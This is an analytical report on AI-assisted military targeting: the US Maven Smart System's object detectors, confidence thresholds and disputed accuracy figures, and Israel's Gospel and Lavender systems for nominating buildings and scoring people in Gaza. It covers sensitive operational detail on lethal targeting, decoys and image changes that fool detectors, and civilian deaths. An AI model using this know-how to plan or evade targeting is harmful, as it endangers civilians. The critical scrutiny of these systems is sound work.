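The detector is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It reads the brightness and colour of every pixel and outputs a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. During training, a second program compares these boxes with the ones people drew and calculates an error, which is larger when a box is in the wrong place, has the wrong class, or has a high score where there is no object. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error,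 and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The detector is not given a definition of a truck, so it learns whatever patterns of edges, shapes and shadows appeared with that label. If every truck in the training images stood on a road, it may learn to use the road to identify trucks.

Engineers test the detector on labelled images it has not seen. They usually score each box by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the human's box, divided by the total area the two cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Many tests require a score of at least 0.5 for a box to count as correct.

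The user sees only boxes whose confidence is above a threshold that somebody has to choose. Suppose a set of test images contains 100 mobile missile launchers. The numbers are invented but follow the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 60 | 2 | 95% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 60% | 75% |
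| 0.3 | 90 | 10 | 210 | 30% | 90% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 finds 50 more launchers and adds 208 false boxes. At a minute per box, an analyst could check the list at 0.9 in about 40 minutes, but the list at 0.3 would take five hours. A commander who expects a missile attack might accept the extra checking. A staff short of analysts would probably set the threshold higher, and would have no way of seeing which launchers it had missed, because the screen doesn't show those that score below the threshold. Human review can remove false boxes, but it does much less about missed launchers unless the reviewers also search the parts of the image where the detector found nothing.

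Precision also depends on the base rate, as it did with the couriers' phones. If the same 100 launchers stood in an area ten times as large, with similar clutter, precision at a threshold of 0.7 would drop from 80 to about 29 per cent.

A confidence score of 0.9 does not always mean a 90 per cent chance of being right. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting model was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 per cent, according to Military Times, citing Defense One. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. A high confidence threshold would filter out few of such a model's errors.

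### Small objects, camouflage and weather

A detector's ability to tell objects apart depends first on how much ground each pixel covers. If a pixel covers 30 centimetres, a nine-metre lorry is 30 pixels long. That may be enough to tell it from a car but not to tell a rocket launcher from a crane. A person seen from above is one or two pixels wide. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that the objects in Maven's imagery could be as small as three pixels.

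Small objects are also harder to locate accurately. If a box is two pixels off both horizontally and vertically, its intersection over union is still 0.92 for an object 100 pixels square, but only 0.47 for an object 10 pixels square. The second score is below the usual cut-off, so a test would count the object as a miss and the box as a false alarm.

One way to improve a detector's score is to give it fewer categories, which leaves it fewer ways to be wrong but makes its output less useful. In an early case that Manson describes, Microsoft, one of the project's suppliers, found the finer categories too hard and cut them to two, people and vehicles. The project had hoped to distinguish men, women and children, and experienced video analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries. Manson noted that the label "person" did not help the military tell who may lawfully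 be attacked. She added that the algorithms have since improved.

Camouflage hides the edges and shapes that a detector relies on. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company called Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front "because they are all still camouflaged". He was talking about his own industry, not Maven, but any detector that works from images has the same difficulty. Decoys can make a detector report targets that aren't there. An inflatable launcher has the right shape, so the detector labels it a launcher, and a sharper picture may not help. Staff would need other evidence, such as engine heat or a record of the vehicle moving. Allen also warned that image changes too slight for a person to notice can reliably fool computer vision.

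A change of terrain or weather can reduce the software's accuracy as much as enemy action can. Snow covers the outlines of vehicles and turns a brown background white, so the image no longer resembles those in the training set. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps who used Maven's software in exercises noticed its performance drop as the weather shifted. They told the developers, who adjusted the algorithm. At other times, operators who saw accuracy falling switched the algorithms off, which Probasco calls justified scepticism. Both remedies require someone to notice the drop, and an operator who knows the terrain is more likely to do so than one who has just arrived.

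### The published accuracy figures

In the comparison that journalists quote most often, human analysts are 84 per cent accurate and Maven about 60 per cent, falling below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Military Times attributes these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and gives bad weather and poor visibility as examples of bad conditions. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as known problems, but gives the figure of under 30 per cent for desert such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. It is therefore unclear from the two accounts which conditions produced the lowest figure.

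Neither account defines "accuracy". The imaginary detector in the table could be called 60 per cent accurate in two senses. At a threshold of 0.7 it finds 60 per cent of the launchers, and at 0.5, 60 per cent of the boxes it draws are correct. An officer needs the first figure to decide whether an area is safe and the second to decide whether to trust a box. The comparison also depends on whether the analysts and the software looked at the same images, and on how long the analysts had. It measures people against software, although the military always planned for people to use the software. An analyst using Maven might do better than either alone, or might copy its mistakes.

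The figures are also old, and Manson said that the detectors began to improve when the United States started using them in 2022 to look for Russian equipment in Ukraine. US officers called what they passed to the Ukrainians "points of interest" rather than "targets" because Washington did not want to become a direct participant in the war. In one case they reported what they took to be a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later, but one strike doesn't show how often the detectors were wrong. Airwars calls Maven's results in that war mixed, and quotes the commander of the 18th Airborne as saying that it "became our laboratory".

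In January 2026 the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, wrote that algorithms can outperform people at identifying objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy". Two months later, during the war with Iran, reporters were still relying on the 2024 numbers. Those numbers are a poor guide to the software of 2026, and nobody outside the programme can tell from them whether it is now as accurate as people.

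### Google leaves and Palantir builds a map

Google was one of Maven's first partners. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter saying the company "should not be in the business of war". Google finished its contract and chose not to pursue another, Tadjdeh reported in *AI Project to Link Military, Silicon Valley*. At Clarifai, a smaller company based in New York, several staff refused to work on the project. Its leaders told Manson that Cukor had persuaded them that better identification would mean fewer mistakes in war.

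Google and Palantir, a data-analysis company, did different work on Project Maven, although journalists often write that Palantir took over from Google. According to Probasco, the main contractor was ECS Federal, which added and dropped suppliers as the military's needs changed and sometimes had several compete on one task. Palantir began as a subcontractor and came to share the lead when it became the main supplier of the user interface and workflow software. Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies took part, and some of the people she interviewed put the number at 70. Manson names Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the companies that make the detection models.

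Palantir's role grew out of a change in the project's direction. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that Cukor wanted a single digital map of the battlefield with AI built in, a decision that was controversial within his own team. The product is the Maven Smart System (MSS). The armed services already had several such maps, but without AI. Probasco's interviewees described a related dispute over moving the project from intelligence analysis to artillery, which took money away from what the intelligence staff had planned.

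A detection model can misidentify an object, and MSS can display a correct detection next to an out-of-date database entry that looks equally authoritative. A strike planned in MSS may not involve a detection model. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites usually come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades.

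### From a marked object to a proposed strike

Drone video of the truck that may be carrying rocket tubes enters MSS alongside satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly units. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reports more than 150 sources of data, while Manson, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), reports more than 179 feeds. A detection model finds the truck, and the platform outlines it in yellow as a potential target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

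A truck marked with a yellow box has not yet been nominated as a target. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration in March 2026 at which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the next steps. The user makes three clicks, "left click, right click, left click", and the object becomes a detection that moves into a workflow, where other people must deal with it.

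The Maven Smart System passes a detection, such as a truck, from the intelligence analyst to the officers who choose targets. The platform adjusts what each person sees to their role and security clearance, so an allied officer may see the truck without seeing the source that revealed it. Staff can add or remove layers of data to check the detection against other evidence. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, search and summarise related documents.

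The software then suggests ways to attack. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which aircraft or guns, and which munitions, should go to each target. Albergotti adds that the system helps staff rank the options, including details such as the fuel each would need. Stanley said people compare the options, select one, and move directly to "actioning" the target. The chain of command approves the request in the same program, and a firing unit receives it. After the strike, analysts can store their damage assessment there. Stanley said all this had once required eight or nine separate systems.

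In the remarks DefenseScoop quotes, Stanley did not mention a collateral damage estimate or legal advice, which doctrine places between finding a truck and firing at it. This omission is weak evidence that staff skip those steps. A former senior defense official, speaking anonymously, called the demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial" and said it did not show everything the platform does. The official also complained that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war with Iran. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. MSS is a decision-support system under the definitions that separate advice from autonomy, even when used by the artillery targeter who told Manson that he found himself clicking "accept,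 accept, accept".

### Twenty people against two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps, which keeps units ready to deploy at short notice, shaped MSS through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole sequence of finding possible targets, narrowing them down to the lawful ones, assigning each to a unit and firing. They began with simulations and finished with live rounds at practice targets. Company engineers sat beside them to teach the software and note their complaints, and the developers issued a new version about every 90 days. Other services joined in October 2021 and NATO members in 2023.

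The best-known claim about Maven comes from these exercises. Probasco wrote in August 2024 that the corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history". She wrote that the corps did this with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq cell.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched a development exercise in June 2023. The corps was a formal partner in the study and supplied data from the system. She gives no reference for the comparison and doesn't say how performance was measured. It could mean targets nominated, targets approved or shots fired, per hour or per day, in one exercise or several. She explains that details of MSS were not fit to publish because the military was using it, so a measure may well exist. Without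 it, the claim is a favourable judgement by people who had seen the system work and whose main sources included the unit that built it.

The figure of 20 counts only the targeting cell. It excludes the companies that wrote the models, the people who labelled the images, the engineers on hand during exercises, and the intelligence staff who supply the data. Probasco does not say whether all 2,000 people in 2003 worked on choosing targets or whether that figure included such support staff. The cell in Iraq also worked in a war, where the enemy hid and civilians lived nearby, while the corps fired at practice targets. The comparison covers output but not how many of the choices were correct.

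Even if the ratio is right, AI may account for only part of it. Probasco writes that without MSS, staff gathered the data, asked permission and matched munitions to targets by hand, with inefficiencies and chances for error at each stage. A shared digital form that moved instantly from desk to desk would save many people's time even without AI detection. Nobody has published a test that separates the two effects.

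Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has used a different baseline for the 2003 invasion. In remarks that Democracy Now! replayed, he said that 50 to 100 people took six months to prepare about 1,000 targets for it, and that in 2026 one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. His 50 to 100 people don't contradict Probasco's 2,000, because planned targets and urgent ones are different jobs, but the difference shows how much the size of the saving depends on who is counted. Taken literally, his figure means that one person working 12 hours a day spent about five minutes on each target. It leaves out the thousands of people who, by Albergotti's account, gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists before a war begins.

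The claims have also grown with repetition. Probasco had written that the 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 cell, but Airwars reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, when he was director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, said they had exceeded it. In 2024 Probasco reported that Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Whitworth said in a speech the next year that Maven could already do this, and Tom's Hardware described the decisions as "targeting recommendations". Manson's figures, in the GZERO report, are 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, with one person deciding each case, they would have 72 seconds for each.

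### Contracts, users and the programme of record

Ownership of Maven changed during the exercises. Around 2022 the Pentagon began dividing the project between the NGA, its own digital and AI office, and its intelligence policy staff. In October 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that Congress was holding up the move. In 2023 the NGA's share became a programme of record, an established programme with its own line in the defence budget. The NGA called it simply Maven. Palantir described it in 2024 as providing the cloud infrastructure, software and AI behind the Pentagon's wider plan to connect its forces, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). MSS, the platform with the map, was not yet a programme of record, and Probasco found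 its long-term prospects unclear.

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for MSS worth up to $480 million, which at first covered five of the military's major commands. A year later it raised the contract's ceiling, the most the government may spend, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. (The headline of the Tom's Hardware article has $13 billion, but its text has $1.3 billion.) For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to widen access to MSS, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

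On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make MSS a programme of record too, by the end of September. He moved its oversight from the NGA to the digital and AI office and gave the Army charge of future contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) noted that every regional command was using the platform by then. Feinberg wrote that the new status would bring stable funding and "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". His memo only ordered the change, so press accounts that say MSS became a programme of record in March are premature. In August a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was still evaluating its "programmatic options", and articles from late September and October do not report that the change had taken effect.

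*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, MSS had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. Manson had counted a little over 25,000 accounts at the end of March, so the two counts probably measure different things. At the same conference, Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

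Most of these users cannot be choosing targets. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some 5,500 Marines used MSS in the month before an August training meeting, and that the Marine Corps had by then moved its routine situation reports onto the platform. From 1 October the corps extended accounts to units at every level, including the reserves. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists troop records and supply data among the information MSS handles. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

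Probasco thinks soldiers adopted MSS because they like it, and that it succeeded partly because it had so little formal structure. She told DefenseScoop in April 2026 that it also raises "really gnarly questions" that Congress would want to oversee. A former senior defense official distinguished between a platform for sharing information, which proposes targets and hands them to people for review, and one that commanders use to direct the attack itself. The official thought programme-of-record status could in theory move MSS from the first to the second, and called that "a big deal." The Pentagon declined to say whether MSS would become the centre of its command network. It cited operational security when DefenseScoop asked how the transition would affect the commands already using MSS in combat.

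## The Gospel: nominating buildings in Gaza

A prepared list of targets runs out if a war lasts long enough. Intelligence officers who had served in earlier operations in Gaza said that the Israeli air force, striking 100 to 200 targets a day, had no targets of military value left after three weeks of the 2014 war and again after ten days of fighting in May 2021. They spoke anonymously to the news sites +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call for *'A mass assassination factory'*, a joint investigation from November 2023.

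The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use to find more targets, mainly buildings and other structures. A related program, Lavender, scores people. Human Rights Watch criticizes the Gospel but does not classify it as an autonomous weapon.

### The targets directorate

When Aviv Kochavi became the IDF's chief of staff in 2019, he ordered the creation of a targets directorate. *Israel’s Targeting AI*, an analysis by Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute in London, says the directorate was meant to fill a "bank" of targets before a war so that the air force would not run short during one. Israel National News reported that the directorate's targeting centre worked on Gaza first and was the first such body to use military intelligence's machine-learning tools to find targets. Major General Tamir Hayman, who headed military intelligence, told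 the staff that their job was to deliver quantity but also "to not disappoint in quality".

Filling the target bank by hand had been slow. The Washington Post, citing 2024 interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, reported that analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated the target before it entered the bank. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, in 2021, had called this kind of work a "human bottleneck" in a book he wrote under a pen name. He championed the Gospel as a way to speed it up.

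### From raw data to a suggestion

The Gospel seems to be a layer on top of many models. The Washington Post reports that hundreds of predictive algorithms feed estimates into it, and that soldiers can use it to search a shared store of intelligence called "the pool". The pool holds intercepted calls and messages, satellite and drone images, social media profiles, and readings from seismic sensors. The IDF's own account (2024) lists similar sources and adds human informants and captured documents.

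One of the algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. Others compared several years of images to find tiny changes in a field. A former officer said that this reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. The software had more trouble with language. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit.

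Accounts differ on what the Gospel produces. The Washington Post's sources describe coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. Sources who spoke to +972 Magazine describe automatic recommendations to attack particular homes. The IDF say that the Gospel only suggests that an analyst focus research on "certain physical objects" more likely to have a military connection, which would leave the analyst to nominate the target.

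Sylvia thought the more modest version was more likely, with a program marking areas of interest and people building targets from there. Software that produced finished targets would have to weigh sources of differing reliability, match them with existing records and estimate civilian harm, and he doubted that commanders would trust it to do so. Some months later, he wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions, and that the evidence pointed to a use of AI that was "more about speed than accuracy".

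In all these accounts, people review the Gospel's suggestions before a strike. Under the IDF's rules, analysts may not rely on the Gospel alone, and nor may anyone else. An analyst must independently examine the basis of a suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. Other specialists then add their assessments, including legal ones, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Early in the war, according to The Washington Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the centre around the clock, and vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours. A soldier who had worked in the directorate told +972 Magazine that staff were judged by how many targets they produced and had no time to examine any of them in depth. His account suggests that the directorate rewarded quantity, but it doesn't show that anyone broke the rules, since an analyst can complete every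 required step quickly.

### Four categories of target

+972 Magazine's sources sorted the targets that Israeli aircraft struck in Gaza into four rough groups:

- Tactical targets are the ordinary military kind, such as weapons stores, rocket launchers, headquarters and armed squads.
- Underground targets are mainly tunnels. Some run beneath houses, which may collapse when the tunnel does.
- "Power targets" are high-rises and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. Three sources who had planned or carried out such strikes in the past said that the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas.
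- Family homes are houses that the IDF attack in order to kill one resident.

Human Rights Watch, relying on press reports, writes that the Gospel identifies targets in all four groups. The original investigation is less definite. It links the software directly to the homes, "among other things", but uses the four groups to describe what the air force hit.

According to the IDF's spokesman, power targets made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets struck in the first five days of the war, which began after Hamas led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. One source said that the staff looked for high-rises with half a floor they could attribute to Hamas, and used it as an excuse to bring down the whole building. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, said that every one of these attacks had a legitimate military target. Both statements could be true of the same tower, because a real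 Hamas office inside it may be a lawful target even if the officer who chose it wanted the building to collapse. The attack would still have to be proportionate. Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war do not recognise "power targets" as a separate category.

### Why a house can stand for a person

A family home enters the system because of who lives there. A person or a program concludes that a man belongs to the armed wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, and another record links him to an address. This makes the house a physical object connected to an armed group, which is what the IDF say the Gospel searches for, and an analyst can open a file on it.

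The sources said that no military activity took place in most of these homes. The lawful target, if there is one, is therefore usually the man who lives there. The law allows an attack on a fighter at home, but the house and his family remain civilian, so the rule of proportionality covers them.

When a building is nominated because a suspected fighter lives there, the file is correct only if the man is a fighter, still lives there, and is inside when the bomb falls. If each condition is true nine times in ten, independently of the others, all three hold in 73 per cent of cases. Sharper satellite images of the building would not improve that figure, because all three conditions are about the man. On 10 October 2023 an airstrike on an apartment block in the Sheikh Radwan district of Gaza City killed 40 people, according to +972 Magazine. Amnesty International found that a member of Hamas did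 live on an upper floor, but that he was out. It is not known whether the Gospel had any part in that strike.

Marking homes also greatly increases the number of possible targets. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Most of its senior officials go into the tunnels when a war starts, which leaves the homes of junior men. A security official who took part in earlier operations said the army did not regularly mark such homes then, but that he understood it could now mark any operative's home, whatever his rank. Software can process 30,000 addresses quickly, but people must first decide that every member's home can be a target. That change of policy, together with looser limits on civilian deaths, may account for much of the rise in the number of targets produced.

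### What the production figures count

Kochavi gave the best-known figures to the newspaper Ynet in 2023, after leaving his post. He said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the fighting of May 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". His wording supports a weaker claim than the roughly 700-fold increase that press accounts usually report. The figure of 50 a year described only some slow years. It cannot have been the normal rate if every target struck came from the target bank, because collecting the 5,000 or more that Israel struck in 2014 would have taken a century. He also compared peacetime years with days of war, when fighters reveal themselves by moving and firing. The "machine" he described was the directorate, which included hundreds of soldiers as well as software.

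Kochavi had made a much smaller claim while still in office. He said that the targets centre now produced a year's worth of targets in a month or two, depending on the arena (Lappin, *IDF Now Identifies "as Many Targets in a Month as It Did in a Year"*). That is a rise of six to twelve times. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, gave an estimate in between. He said that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that the Gospel could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days (Brumfiel, 2023, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*).

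The figure of 12,000 is a count of strikes, though writers have often taken it for the system's output. It comes from an IDF statement of 2 November 2023, the 27th day of the war. According to the Times of Israel, the IDF said in the statement that its targets centre had identified some 1,200 new targets and that it had struck more than 12,000. Defense Mirror's *Over 12,000 Targets in Gaza Attacked* gives the same two numbers, citing the Israeli Air Force. The 12,000 figure also fits the running total of strikes, which was 11,000 the day before, according to L'Orient Today's *Israeli army says it hit 11,000 Gaza 'terror targets' since war's start* (2023), and 14,000 six days later, according to the IDF's *Daily Recap* (2023).

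News reports confused the figures from the start. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* described 12,000 targets as "identified" in its headline but as struck in its text, and Asianet Newsable reported the 1,200 new targets as 1,200 dead terrorists. The Washington Post later wrote that the IDF had credited the Gospel with helping to bomb all 12,000 targets.

The IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024) gives a later count, up to 2 April 2024, and separates the targets that the centre marked during the war from those marked earlier. The daily rates below are the number of targets divided by the number of days, except where the source gave a rate.

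| Source | What the figure counts | Figure | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, quoted by +972 Magazine | New Gaza targets in some earlier years | 50 a year | 0.14 |
| Kochavi, quoted by +972 Magazine | New targets in May 2021 | 100 a day | 100 |
| Mimran, quoted by Brumfiel | What the Gospel can suggest | 200 in 10–12 days | 17–20 |
| Ynetnews | Directorate's average output, as reported in November 2023 | 150 a day | 150 |
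| The Times of Israel | New targets, to 2 November 2023 | 1,200 | 44 |
| IDF | Targets marked by the centre during the war, to 2 April 2024 | 3,600 | 20 |
| The Times of Israel | Targets struck, to 2 November 2023 | 12,000 | 444 |
| IDF | Targets struck from the air, to 2 April 2024 | 32,000 | 179 |

The rate was 44 a day if the centre found the 1,200 targets over the whole 27 days. If it found them after the ground offensive began on 27 October, as The Times of Israel's wording may imply, the rate was about 170 a day, close to the figure in Ynetnews. Over six months the official average was 20 a day, a fifth of what Kochavi claimed for 2021.

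None of these numbers shows how many targets the software suggested. The IDF say that only an analyst can identify a target, so their 1,200 and 3,600 presumably count suggestions and other finds that had already passed a human check. They have not published how many suggestions analysts rejected, or how many targets commanders then approved or turned down. The directorate's total also includes targets that are not buildings. Ynetnews describes how a sensor detected an anti-tank squad preparing to fire and a jet killed the squad within six minutes.

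The Gospel's share of the strikes is just as uncertain. The 3,600 targets marked during the war equal about a ninth of the 32,000 struck from the air, but the IDF had used the Gospel since 2021, so some of the targets already in the bank may have come from it too. Other strikes did not come from a target list. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that over the first four months troops on the ground had called in 7,000 strikes in Gaza against immediate threats or at urgent request. Even with these and the several thousand targets from before the war, well over 10,000 strikes remain unexplained. Aircraft may have hit some targets repeatedly, and field commands may have found others without the centre.

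### When the bank runs low

Zitun reported in *IDF: Most main targets in Gaza have been hit* that in May 2021 intelligence officials thought the target bank was almost depleted, just as the operation seemed to be ending. The new centre was already operating by then, and a senior officer quoted in Ahronheim's *The IDF at the Forefront of Artificial Intelligence* said it produced hundreds of targets as the fighting developed. Either the centre produced targets more slowly than the military struck them, or the officials were counting only the most important ones.

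In 2023 the government wanted to destroy Hamas, and the campaign had no such natural end. Ynetnews reported that the directorate entered the war with several thousand targets in Gaza and had never rehearsed a war on this scale. At 444 strikes a day, a bank of 5,000 targets would last 11 days. Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that the bank ran low and that the IDF turned to the Gospel to refill it and keep up the pace.

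Earlier that year, the officer in charge of the bank had told the Jerusalem Post that the army could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. But by the IDF's own figures, it struck ten targets in the first 27 days for every new one the centre found. Anyone vetting suggestions that autumn was therefore doing so during a shortage of targets. Rejecting a suggestion left one fewer target for aircraft that were ready to fly, and nobody would quickly find out if an approval was wrong.

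The directorate has since built a target bank for Iran. In Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*, a military source conceded that most of those targets were also buildings, but argued that an enemy who loses his headquarters makes mistakes and has to rebuild instead of fighting.

### The model and its testing

Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, engineers train a model on confirmed examples, here perhaps buildings that Hamas is known to have used, and on many unchecked ones. The model then identifies unchecked buildings that resemble the confirmed ones. The organisation infers this method from an Israeli officer's talk about a tool for finding people, so its conclusion about the Gospel, which nominates buildings, is an educated guess.

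The system's recommendations would depend heavily on the examples used to train it. A former official described the approach to The Washington Post as training AI "to imitate the work of the targeting officer". A model trained that way learns which buildings officers tended to approve. If officers had wrongly marked a certain kind of workshop as a target for years, the model would mark more of them.

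The IDF say that their tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error, but they have not published an error rate, a test set or the score at which the software recommends a building. Two people told The Washington Post that an internal audit had found one language tool less accurate than a human officer. According to Sylvia, the IDF's stated goal is a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and the analyst's. Such a match would be good evidence of accuracy if the analyst worked without seeing the Gospel's recommendation, but in the procedure the IDF describe, the analyst starts from it.

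Senior commanders could not easily count the software's mistakes either. An analyst could click through to the data behind a prediction, but the reports commanders received did not mark whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former official doubted that the reports' writers always knew. +972 Magazine and Local Call had no figures for how many fighters the strikes on homes had killed, and without them nobody outside the IDF can work out how often the right man was in a marked house.

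## Lavender and Where's Daddy: scoring and locating people in Gaza

In Israel's earlier wars in Gaza, intelligence officers identified few people as fighters to be bombed at home, and they did so slowly. According to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, the army reserved the label "human target" for senior commanders, whom its legal rules allowed it to kill at home even with civilians nearby. The list held a few dozen names. For each one, an officer had to confirm the man's rank, find his address and contact details, and find out when he was at home.

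After the attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the label to every member of Hamas's armed wing. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for its investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), which dates the change to an order at 1 p.m. on the day of the attack. The order let the military strike rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, according to a summary in Gulf Daily News.

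The army did not know who most of these men were because, according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war. A program called Lavender reportedly found them. Abraham's account of the program comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war, and the IDF rejects much of it.

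### How Lavender scores people

Abraham's sources said that Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The Jerusalem Post reports that the program dates from 2020 and that three people familiar with it described a similar score to The Washington Post. Those three said a person's score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address or phone number, or was named in Hamas files.

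Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, recommended much the same in his 2021 book. He wanted "hundreds and thousands" of such features, drawn from photographs, phone contacts, social media and battlefield information. People would choose the features at first, and the machine would later find more. Most of his examples describe who a person knows and how they live. Some of them also fit civilians who flee the fighting, as with SKYNET's warning signs.

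Human Rights Watch used the book and a February 2023 talk by Unit 8200's head of data science and AI to work out how the software learns. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The method he described is positive-unlabelled learning, which Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses too.

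The method suits intelligence agencies, which keep files on suspected fighters but seldom confirm that anyone is a civilian. The unlabelled people are a mixture of civilians and unidentified fighters, although Human Rights Watch describes them as "negative".

One common version of the method trains the software to tell people on file from everyone else. Take all the people who share a certain pattern of data, and let p be the share of them who are really members. Let c be the share of all members whom the agency already has on file. If the files are a random sample of the membership, then:

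score = c × p

Suppose the agency has files on a tenth of the group's members, and 80 per cent of people with a certain pattern belong to the group. Those people score 8 per cent, because most of the members among them aren't on file. The ranking is still correct, since a higher probability of membership always gives a higher score. To turn the score into a probability, engineers must divide it by the share of members on file, which they can only estimate because nobody has a full list of members. A rating of 80 from such a system therefore doesn't necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance of membership.

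The files in Gaza were probably not a random sample. If Israel tracked senior men and neglected junior ones, the software learned mainly what senior men's data looked like. It would tend to miss junior fighters who lived differently from their seniors, and to mark civilians whose contacts resembled a commander's.

Errors in the training data do more damage. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The team included civil defence workers, who do rescue work, and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. The source did not consider either group militants. Software trained on those examples would give high ratings to other people whose calls and travel resemble those of rescue workers.

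Human Rights Watch says the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is too strong for the method as a whole, because it can rank people usefully and an army can test it by investigating a sample of the people it marks. The criticism is fairer when applied to a single high score that nobody has investigated.

### The cut-off and the 37,000

Someone has to decide how high a score makes a person a target. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the Unit 8200 officer said in his talk, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. Abraham's sources said the threshold changed with the demand for targets. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold" because superiors were shouting for more.

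As with Maven's detector, a lower threshold also produces more mistakes. B. said that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the machine then "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

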